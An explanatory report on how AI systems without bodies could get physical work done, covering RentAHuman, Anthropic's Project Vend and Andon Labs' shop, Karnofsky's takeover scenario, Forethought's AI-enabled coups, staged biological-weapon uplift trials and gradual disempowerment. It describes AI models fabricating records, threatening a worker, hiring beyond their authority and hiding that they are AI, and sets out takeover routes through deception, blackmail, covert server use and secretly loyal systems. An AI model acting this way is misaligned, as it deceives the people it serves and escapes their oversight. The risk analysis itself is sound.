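An AI system could hire people to do physical work it can't do itself, as employers often do. Someone who wants a shop repainted has to choose a colour and recognise a bad job, but doesn't need to know how to paint.

When people do the physical work, the AI has to know enough to ask for the right thing, have a way to check the result, and give people a reason to cooperate. How much physical knowledge this takes depends mostly on whether someone already offers the whole job as a service. A hired painter or courier, for example, brings the skill and most of the knowledge. If nobody offers the service, the AI has to divide the job into tasks that people will do and then make the results fit together, which takes a much better understanding of the physical world.

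### Paying strangers

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people and hire them for errands. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, the company claims that more than 500,000 people in over 100 countries have registered to be hired. The figure doesn't show how many of them an AI has hired.

Actual use looks much smaller. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 were posted through the software interfaces that agents use, although people can use them too. The site showed 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no record of anyone filling the job. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing. The 303 listings had attracted 50,953 applications, so the site was short of real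 jobs rather than willing workers.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) repeated the exercise on 31 May and found 981 listings, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Requesters had cancelled 531. After promotions and other posts that offered no task were removed, 779 remained. Only 72 of those, from 20 display names, carried a label naming an agent or bot as the requester. These labels aren't reliable, because in February the site described nearly every requester as human, including all those who used the software interfaces. Some agents may have hired people without saying so, but neither count suggests that this happens on a large scale.

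The May listings also show how a distant employer checks physical work. Requesters wanted photos in 37 percent of the 779 listings, video in 27 percent and proof of location in 11 percent. A photo is good evidence that a parcel is on a doorstep, but poor evidence of what is inside it. An AI could check some jobs directly. For example, if it paid someone to plug in a server, it could check whether the server came online. For other jobs, it could pay a second stranger to inspect the work.

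Paying people fails when they don't turn up, fake the evidence, or refuse a job that looks criminal. The website can also block suspicious tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings for fraudulent accounts, impersonation and reconnaissance, and showed that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. RentAHuman had no such screening at the time. Larger purchases also face a legal obstacle. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an AI agent has no legal identity, so any contract it makes has to belong to somebody else, such as its developer or the company that owns the account, which gives investigators someone to question.

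### Persuasion, deception and threats

An AI could also get people to cooperate without paying them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, give examples in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI could blackmail people, trick them, or just ask for help.

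Their examples of persuasion are mostly accidental. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that flattered its users, many of them demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to recruit supporters. Another model's output led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These cases show that people will act on what a model tells them when doing so takes little effort and carries little risk, but not that a model could talk someone into a crime or keep them loyal for years while friends and journalists argue the other side. A volunteer who believes in the cause probably needs less checking than a paid stranger, but can stop believing in it.

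Deception works by giving each person a part of the job that looks harmless. RentAHuman is already set up in a way that helps, since Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers see a description of the task but not what the requester wants it for. The AI has to understand the whole project well enough to disguise it, so deception needs more physical knowledge than the other methods. It also has a hidden cost, which is that a worker who doesn't know the purpose of a step is less likely to notice when it goes wrong. The earlier 50-step job, with a 5 percent chance of error per step, succeeded about 61 percent of the time when the helper caught four mistakes out of five. If a deceived helper catches only two out of five, the chance falls to

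$$\bigl(1 - 0.05 \times 0.6\bigr)^{50} \approx 22\%.$$

The arrangement ends when workers compare notes or someone gets curious.

An AI that coerces someone needs to know more about the victim than about the task. It might threaten to reveal an embarrassing secret, or lock the records a hospital depends on. If the victim is an expert, the AI can also use expertise it lacks. But people who act under threat have reason to go to the police, do the work badly or stop as soon as they safely can, so checking their work matters most when the AI relies on coercion. Threats are better suited to single acts that the AI can confirm from a distance, such as unlocking a door, than to months of skilled work. Pressure can also fail, as it did with the software maintainer in AISI's incident.

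### Authority inside an organisation

An AI that a company has put in charge doesn't have to find workers or persuade them to help, because following its instructions is part of their job. It can check their work as any manager does, through stock records, cameras and reports from other staff.

*Project Vend* describes a small version of this that Anthropic tried with Andon Labs, the company behind the butter-delivery test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, choosing the stock, setting the prices and dealing with customers by text message. The model was told that it had no body but could pay people at Andon Labs by the hour to restock the shelves or inspect the machine.

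The model lost money, but none of the failures Anthropic lists came from misunderstanding physical objects. It gave discounts to anyone who pushed for them, sold metal cubes at a loss, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It also made up a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service.

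Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a follow-up with newer models. Anthropic gave them better records of costs and made them research prices and delivery times before promising anything. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. People still had to approve every purchase, and staff who tried to fool the model often succeeded. When an employee reported shoplifting, the model tried to hire that employee as a guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

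Andon Labs has since put an agent called Luna, also based on Claude, in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease and gave the agent $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. Luna found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Luna can also ask staff for photos of the shop. It did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI.

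The record of Andon Labs' AI-run shop suggests that people are still involved in its decisions, although co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that AI agents are now running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. Andon Labs is the legal employer, and its staff handle staffing problems. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the shop's AI manager, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a person told it to look up an attendance policy that it had written and forgotten. In September 2026, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

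These experiments are tiny and don't use the strongest available models. Still, the difficulties in them came from the models' memory, judgement and gullibility rather than from getting shelves stacked or walls painted. The experiments also depend on an owner who wants the AI to have authority and can withdraw it in minutes.

### Whether AI without bodies could defeat humanity

Running a shop is a long way from taking over the world. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could nevertheless get there without bodies and without being cleverer than people. He assumes for the sake of argument that they want to overthrow humanity and cooperate with one another, and asks only whether they could win. His argument has five main steps:

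1. Someone trains an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.
2. Training takes so much more computing power than running the finished system that the same computers could then run several hundred million copies for about a year.
3. The copies earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there may be billions of them.
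4. They acquire an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down.
5. From there they recruit more people and develop, build or hijack enough weapons to overpower everyone else.

Karnofsky takes the numbers in step 2 from estimates by Ajeya Cotra, who also studies AI risk, and assumes such a system arrives around 2036. He compares the result to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack us using only the internet.

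All five steps require thinking, and the last two also require physical work. Karnofsky suggests several ways the AIs could manage those two. They could recruit human allies by deceiving or threatening them, or by honestly promising to treat them well after the takeover. The allies would buy or rent the headquarters in their own names, so it would legally be ordinary human property and the authorities might not recognise the danger. Alternatively, the AIs could secretly use the servers of the company that runs them while appearing to do its work. If people had already put AIs in charge of drones and other weapons, the AIs could use these to defend some territory, or make a deal with a government.

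Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an AI that can talk to users isn't really trapped on its owner's servers, noting that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an imprisoned boss has people outside who know him, fear him and may expect to see him again. An AI would have to build that loyalty through messages. But the reaction to the loss of GPT-4o suggests that an AI with millions of users would start with somewhat more human support than Lee expects.

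Karnofsky's argument doesn't show that any existing model could defeat humanity, and someone who thinks language models will never match a good remote worker can reject it at step 1. That objection is about the models' general ability rather than their control of a body, since remote workers don't use physical skill on the job. The argument does assume that AI has plenty of physical knowledge, because human engineers who work remotely have it.

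### Many people over a long time

A more direct objection is that hundreds of millions of minds can't pour concrete. Large physical projects need many people to cooperate for years, and some of them will refuse or reveal the project. Lee made this case about secret weapons factories. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how small groups could seize power, agrees that raising a significant military force currently takes so many people so long that secrecy is virtually impossible.

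A simple formula shows why numbers matter. Suppose $n$ people understand a project's true purpose, and each has a probability $q$ of reporting it in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that the secret lasts $t$ years is

$$(1-q)^{nt}.$$

If $q$, each person's yearly chance of revealing the secret, is 1 percent, ten people have about a 90 percent chance of keeping it for a year. A thousand people have less than one chance in a trillion of keeping it for three years. If $q$ is only 0.1 percent, their chance is about 5 percent. Real people don't act independently, since fear or loyalty can keep a whole group silent and one defector can encourage others, but the larger group would need very strong loyalty to keep the secret.

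The formula counts only people who understand a project's purpose, so it is a weak objection to scenarios in which the project looks ordinary. Builders, electricians and guards already work on data centres for AI companies without being part of a conspiracy, and an AI headquarters made up of servers would look much the same to them. A weapons factory is harder to explain unless the customer is a government, which can build one openly. The objection is therefore strong against scenarios in which an AI secretly raises an army with human workers, and much weaker against those in which it rents servers, hijacks existing weapons or works with a state.

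Forethought describes a secret military build-up in which AI has automated both the design and the manufacture of the weapons. Machines replace the workers who might leak the secret, so the scenario depends on robots. This report later discusses how quickly such machines could arrive.

An AI that wants lasting control also has to keep people working for it. Workers who will build a data centre for an ordinary wage may walk out once they learn that it serves the AI, so the AI would have to go on paying, deceiving or frightening them. Dictators have done this for decades, but with the help of officials and soldiers, and Forethought thinks AI could change that reliance on other people.

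### Leaders who already command people

An AI that works for a president or a general can most easily get people to do physical work for it. It needs to know little about the tasks themselves, since the police already know how to arrest someone, and it can learn from the state's own reports whether they did. This fails if people refuse. Forethought notes that even dictators need others to keep them in power, and that the reluctance of soldiers and officials to follow illegal orders has always been an important check on leaders.

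Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could weaken that check. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company, most likely its chief executive, could give its systems a secret loyalty that survives testing and passes from one generation to the next. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and have far better strategy, hacking and weapons design than their opponents. All three depend on AI that is better than the top human experts in the relevant fields, which Forethought stresses was far beyond what existed in 2025.

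Two of the report's examples need no robots. In the first, a head of state has sole access to AI that excels at strategy, persuasion and law. He wins elections by landslides, watches the population, takes selected opponents to court and arranges a cyberattack that looks like the work of a foreign power. He uses the attack as an excuse for emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. Police and soldiers still carry out his orders, most of which look lawful at the time.

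In the second example, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers hack it so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support. Human troops then seize the main government buildings and nobody organises a defence. Forethought says that ordinary coups also often succeed because they look certain to succeed, so people don't resist.

The other four routes use military AI. A head of state could order robot soldiers to seize power if their designers had made them obey him above the law. Their developer could do the same if it had secretly made them loyal to itself, and a skilled enough hacker could take control of them. These three routes work only if the armed forces have already deployed such robots. The robots need not have replaced the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. The fourth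 route is the secret build-up by automated factories. To guard against the first route, Forethought recommends that no single person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup.

The table sorts the steps by what would have to replace the people who do them now.

| Step | People a leader needs today | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to watch, censor or prosecute | Civil servants, analysts and lawyers | Software |
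| Political strategy and propaganda | Advisers and party staff | Software |
| Hiding a loyalty to one person in new AI systems | AI developers | Software |
| Convincing officers that a coup has already won | Fellow plotters | Software, if officers rely on one AI adviser |
| Arresting legislators and holding buildings | Soldiers and police | Robots |
| Building a private army in secret | Engineers and factory workers | Software for the design, automated factories for the rest |
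| Keeping power and transport running during a strike | Manual workers | Robots |

An AI-enabled coup is a class 1 scenario because people can do every physical step in the first two examples. A coup doesn't require robot soldiers, though they would make one more likely to succeed because no human soldier would have to decide whether to obey.

Staying in power indefinitely is more demanding. Forethought suggests that a new ruler could defeat strikes by replacing the strikers with AI, and could later replace even loyal supporters, until the ruler needed nobody's cooperation. Software might be enough to replace tax inspectors and censors, but a ruler who wanted to depend on no one would also need robots to replace soldiers, police officers and the crews who repair power lines.

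## Biological weapons, stage by stage

Unlike a general planning a coup, whose soldiers already know how to hold a building, people who want to make a biological weapon seldom have trained staff. They have to do unfamiliar laboratory work themselves, on living material that dies or changes if handled badly. The pandemic scenario is class 1 for mass harm because trained people can do this work, but written advice may not help enough to matter when a task requires hands-on skill. How much it helps depends on the stage of the work.

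### Where text can help

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divides what a group has to do into ideation (planning the attack), acquisition (getting what it needs), magnification (producing the pathogen or toxin in quantity), formulation (preparing it to survive storage and use) and release.

| Stage | Main obstacle | Could text advice reduce it? |
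|---|---|---|
| Planning | Information and judgement | Yes, since the work is reading and reasoning |
| Acquisition | Equipment and materials, some of them legally restricted | A little; advice supplies neither materials nor permission |
| Production | Hands-on skill and equipment | Partly; it can explain a step or a failure but not do the work |
| Preparation | Specialised skill that few people have | Less, because there is less published experience to draw on |
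| Release | Organisation and some skill | Partly; it can help with plans but not with carrying them out |

These are rough judgements. Organisation matters at every stage because each person's work depends on what others did earlier. The shortages also add up. MITRE (2024), a US research organisation, expects a lack of tacit knowledge, materials and equipment to hinder AI-assisted biotechnology for most who try it.

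A failure at any stage ends the attempt, so if $p_i$ is the chance of getting through stage $i$ after completing the earlier ones, the chance of completing all five is

$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5.$$

A hypothetical group with a 50 percent chance of success at planning and a 10 percent chance at each of the other stages has an overall chance of 1 in 20,000. Perfect planning advice would double that to 1 in 10,000. Advice that doubled the chance at every stage would raise the overall chance to 1 in 625. An adviser that helps only with planning is therefore much less worrying than one that also helps in the laboratory.

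OpenAI's experiment covered all five stages but tested only written answers. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered questions about each stage. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Accuracy with GPT-4 was higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and inconclusive.

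GPT-4 is long out of date, and later results on computer-based tasks are much stronger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of such tasks in biology. It adds that language models may help substantially more with this kind of work than with physical laboratory work.

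### The tacit knowledge argument

Laboratory work involves a good deal of skill that is hard to put into writing, like a baker's ability to tell by touch when dough is ready. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues that delicate procedures require muscle memory and sense memory, which people get from hands-on mentoring rather than from reading.

The fullest argument that the need for such know-how protects us from biological weapons is in Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2012 article that she later developed into a book of the same name. For the book, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to handling. A procedure that worked last week may fail today, and someone has to know what to change. She concludes that lack of access to this specialised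 knowledge is the greatest barrier to making biological weapons, ahead of equipment or money.

She also argues that a programme's success depends on how it divides the work, who manages it and whether colleagues talk to each other, because much of the necessary know-how passes between people who work side by side. Secrecy makes this harder, since keeping teams apart so that nobody can expose the whole programme also stops them from learning from one another.

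The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme in history. It employed tens of thousands of people and continued in secret after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley titled her chapter on it "Failed Integration". Different institutions handled research, production and military use, and secrecy limited what each could learn from the others. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, likewise finds that a militarily useful weapon takes more than "money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". It also takes the accumulated experience of people who have done the work.

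The Soviet programme did make weapons, although it got less for its effort than outsiders would expect of such a rich organisation. Its record therefore doesn't show that the task was too hard. A small group couldn't waste effort on that scale, but it also wouldn't have to meet an army's requirements.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, is the closer comparison for a small group. It had plenty of money and scientifically trained members, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. According to Ouagrham-Gormley's article, problems of organisation and secrecy constrained the cult as they did larger programmes. A good adviser might have spotted some of its technical mistakes, but it is harder to see how a chatbot would have made a secretive religious group run like a laboratory or made its members report bad news to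 their leader.

A more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that people who expect AI to make expertise unnecessary overrate written knowledge and underrate the work of joining the stages. Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that AI does not remove the barrier. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), she says that new tools create problems that require new kinds of expertise to solve.

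### How much of it is really tacit

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the argument puts very different skills under one name. They write for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each:

- Handling liquids and keeping things sterile takes days with a supervisor or weeks without one.
- Carrying out a procedure in the right order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months.
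- Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years.
- Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

They argue that Ouagrham-Gormley writes mostly about the last two, while the simplest route to misuse requires only the first two. Many people acquire those. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone. The argument depends mostly on the claim about the simplest route, which readers can't easily check because the evidence would be a guide to making a weapon.

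In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) give the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work. But chemicals don't have to be kept alive, and Ouagrham-Gormley's argument begins with the unpredictability of living things.

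Some tacit knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down. An experienced virologist who can tell what probably went wrong in a failed experiment could explain her judgement if someone asked. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio researchers led, tests this kind of judgement. Its 322 questions, written by practising virologists, cover problems that come up in the laboratory, and many include an image. Each question comes with several statements, and the person or model has to pick every correct one and none of the others. With five statements there are $2^5 = 32$ possible answers, so guessing would succeed about 3 percent of the time.

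Virologists answering questions in their own specialities, with internet access, averaged about 22 percent. They averaged 21.1 percent on a text-only subset, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the difficulty isn't mainly in reading the images. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent in early 2025. That was better than 94 percent of the experts, according to a senior researcher on the trial described below, writing for METR (2026). Since o3 is now well over a year old, its score is a minimum for what current models know.

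This seriously weakens the claim that text can't convey practical laboratory judgement, but it doesn't show whether an untrained person could use that judgement. An expert wrote each question, chose which details to mention and used the right technical terms. A beginner may not realise that an experiment has failed, or know which details matter.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. Earlier public trials had involved at most ten people or covered only short tasks. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models and 76 to use only the internet. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI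 offered in summer 2025, with safety filters off.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The three central tasks of the five (growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus) together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The people who judged the samples didn't know which participants had used a language model.

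Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2 percent) completed all three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The models gave no visible benefit on this main measure.

Participants with models did better on some individual tasks. With models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. Participants with models also got further through the procedures on average. For 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the model group reached that step.

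Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the eight weeks, people who had the models came to think less of them, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out. The obvious explanation for YouTube's ranking is that a video shows how someone holds the flask, but Hong and colleagues can't separate this from poor use of the models. Two in five participants with models never uploaded an image, even though the models could have commented on one.

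### What the trial rules out

A comparison of four successes with five is weak evidence, because two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

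Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The language models could therefore have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The estimated probability that they helped was about 85 percent.

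So the trial is real evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn beginners into competent virologists in two months. A fivefold effect on a typical task is well outside the interval, but a doubling is inside it. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial had failed to answer its main question, which is a reason to trust it less than a result they had planned for. (It would be a mistake to multiply 1.42 by itself for every task in a long project. For the three central tasks together, the same statistical model gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.)

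The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could work only in fixed sessions for eight weeks and couldn't ask anyone for help. A real group might take a year and include someone with a biology degree.

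The result surprised specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it came out. The median forecast was 12 percent success without models and 27 percent with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. People with strong forecasting records, most of them not biologists, came closest, at 8 and 16 percent. Perhaps virologists have forgotten how hard their work was to learn. If so, that supports Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, since experts who no longer notice a skill are unlikely to write it down.

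By contrast, more than half of the novices without a language model managed to grow cells, well above what Hong and colleagues had expected for a task they thought would take personal teaching. On this task, Jia and colleagues seem right that a beginner can learn basic technique in weeks.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands

The trial at first seemed to confirm that physical skill, rather than knowledge, was the bottleneck. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, which requires only information, and then assemble them in the laboratory. Of the 60 people in the model group who got as far as requesting materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to produce the correct result.

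Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat records and found that many of the 56 had requested the right pieces along with others, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another 4 used the wrong method. That left only 29 people whose approach could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41 percent, which is about twice the 21 percent that the original count implies.

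So more than half of these participants failed at least partly because of a mistake that took no manual skill to avoid. The models had often given wrong advice. Unlike the homeowner, who could see that the boiler's pressure gauge hadn't moved, a novice had no way to notice the error, because a wrong stretch of DNA looks just like a right one.

This changes what the trial implies for newer models, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If all 60 participants had received and followed correct advice, and 41 percent had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been the more careful workers. It also covers only one of the three central tasks.

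After the forecasters learned the 2025 result, their median prediction for the model group's success rate was 7 percent if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. They made those predictions before the reanalysis, when poor manual skill still seemed to explain the low success rate. No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Reflection AI ran a small trial with such models, but it tested written plans, not laboratory work.

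Part of the reason is that these trials take a long time. According to METR, setting up a trial of this size took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while the 2025 trial was running. Evidence of this quality will therefore usually be about models that people have stopped using. Cost, at $1.9 million, was less of an obstacle.

### The developers' thresholds

AI companies have to decide on safeguards before such evidence exists. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach its high-risk level for helping people with little scientific training. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says the company is acting early because waiting to see whether a biological incident happens would be unacceptable.

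Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, takes its definition of CB-1 from the company's policy: a model meets the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons and much scarcer expertise.

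Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It also treats the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse.

With the CB-1 label, the company says in effect that its models could significantly help the kind of people whom models barely helped in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Some of the difference may be real progress, since the company's models are a year newer. But the standard of proof is also different. A company can be right to protect against a capability even when it isn't certain the model has it, so the label doesn't mean that novices have succeeded at a laboratory bench with the model's help.

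The CB-2 judgement needs care for the opposite reason, because a model can fall short of the threshold and still help a great deal. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to the policy, describes how Anthropic reworded the threshold in 2026. The older wording was about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The newer wording requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it appears to raise the bar.

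Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 didn't cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to its assessment reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on the later Mythos 5.1. An outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this verdict depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with people, which again raises the problem of time.

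### Laboratories that supply the hands

Someone without laboratory skills could in principle pay a laboratory to do the work. Contract laboratories use their own staff to run experiments for customers. Automated laboratories run some experiments with software-controlled machines, and customers may be able to send instructions over the internet. Both kinds of laboratory let a person or an AI direct physical work from a distance.

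Contract laboratories are staffed by people, so a scenario that uses one stays in class 1. Their staff have the skill that novices lack and would catch many of the mistakes that spoiled the novices' work. That skill also means they can often tell what the work is for, and people running a legitimate business could lose their licence and go to prison for helping.

Automated laboratories matter more for the question of physical competence, because they might remove the need for people. Language models are already strong on the knowledge side of this work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that language model agents did better than the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 suggested changes that made a common procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient.

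The machines are the weaker side. Laboratory automation works best on routine jobs that someone has set up in advance, such as moving measured amounts of liquid between plates. People still load the materials, clean and repair the equipment, and handle problems the software wasn't designed for. General-purpose robots can't yet replace them. In the tests described earlier, robots were unreliable even at putting tubes into a rack. The owner of an automated laboratory also decides who may use it and for what.

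Under the grading rule, a step that a connected machine already does is grade 0. Automation can therefore move some production steps from grade 1 to grade 0, and will probably move more as equipment improves. It changes acquisition, preparation and release much less, because they happen mostly outside the machine.

### Trained people, novices and AI alone

Misuse by trained people is class 1 and requires the least from the AI. The attackers can do the physical work and have much of the tacit knowledge, so a model only has to fill gaps, for example in a neighbouring speciality that nobody in the group has studied. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, told The Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise in such cases, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. The same report mentions five cases that Anthropic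 disclosed in September 2026, in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work, though legitimate laboratories do similar experiments. No trial has measured how much models help trained people do this work at the bench. According to METR's account, such studies would be harder to run than the one with novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. The physical-competence objection has almost no force here, but the organisational barriers that hampered the Soviet programme still matter.

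Misuse by novices is also class 1, and here the objection has some force, because novices lack physical skill too. The trial suggests that a 2025 model did little to make up for this. It is unknown how much better a current model would do, though the reanalysis gives a reason to expect some improvement. Even a small chance of success matters more when many people could try. An estimated 30,000 people can already create new pathogens, and more than four times that number graduate in biology in the United States in a single year. Hardly any of those graduates would want to hurt anyone, so the danger depends at least as much on how many people would try as on how well a model can teach.

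An AI that carried out an attack without human help would need machines to acquire materials, do the laboratory work, and prepare and release the weapon, so this route is currently class 2. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published in October 2026, finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials, run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen or released one. If the AI recruited people instead, the scenario would return to class 1, and the AI would face the difficulties of paying or deceiving them. A fully automated laboratory would let it use people for fewer jobs, but someone would still have to carry things in and out of the building.

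## Gradual loss of human control through economic and political replacement

In the structural scenario introduced at the start, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, firms and ministries hand decisions to AI until people keep their formal authority but can't use it. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition alone could cause this, even if AI improves in small steps and no AI systems coordinate to seize power. Once machines are better or cheaper than people at labour, decisions, art and even companionship, institutions that still rely on people fall behind those that use machines.

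### Why institutions serve people

Institutions look after people partly because citizens can vote a government out and customers can stop buying from a firm, and partly because institutions need people. Any government, including a dictatorship, collects little tax and has a poor army without healthy, educated workers. If AI removes that need, people have only their votes and purchases to protect them.

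Taxes show how the pressure weakens. Suppose a government gets a share $a$ of its revenue from AI companies and the rest from a flat tax on wages. If everyone's wages fall by a fraction $x$, it loses a fraction

$$\frac{\Delta R}{R} = (1-a)\,x$$

of its revenue $R$. When all its revenue comes from wages, a 10 percent fall in pay costs it 10 percent of its income. When 90 percent comes from AI companies, the same fall costs it 1 percent. Ministers may still care about their citizens, but the budget no longer gives them much reason to.

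*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to states that depend on oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the government spends oil money on its citizens. The comparison works better for political power, since Saudis can't vote out their rulers however well off they are. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is a stable democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. That timing supports the paper's recommendation to tax the use of AI before governments lose their reason to share the proceeds. Governments may not act in time, and *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats short-sighted policy as one of the causes of gradual disempowerment.

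### What AI would need in the economy, the state and culture

In the economy, software is enough to replace people who choose suppliers, approve loans, keep accounts or manage staff. Replacing the people who lay pipes takes robots. If AI automates only office work, many people will still have jobs, but it isn't obvious what those jobs will pay. Suppose output $Y$ depends on office work $C$ and manual work $M$ according to a standard type of formula,

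$$Y = C^{0.6}\,M^{0.4},$$

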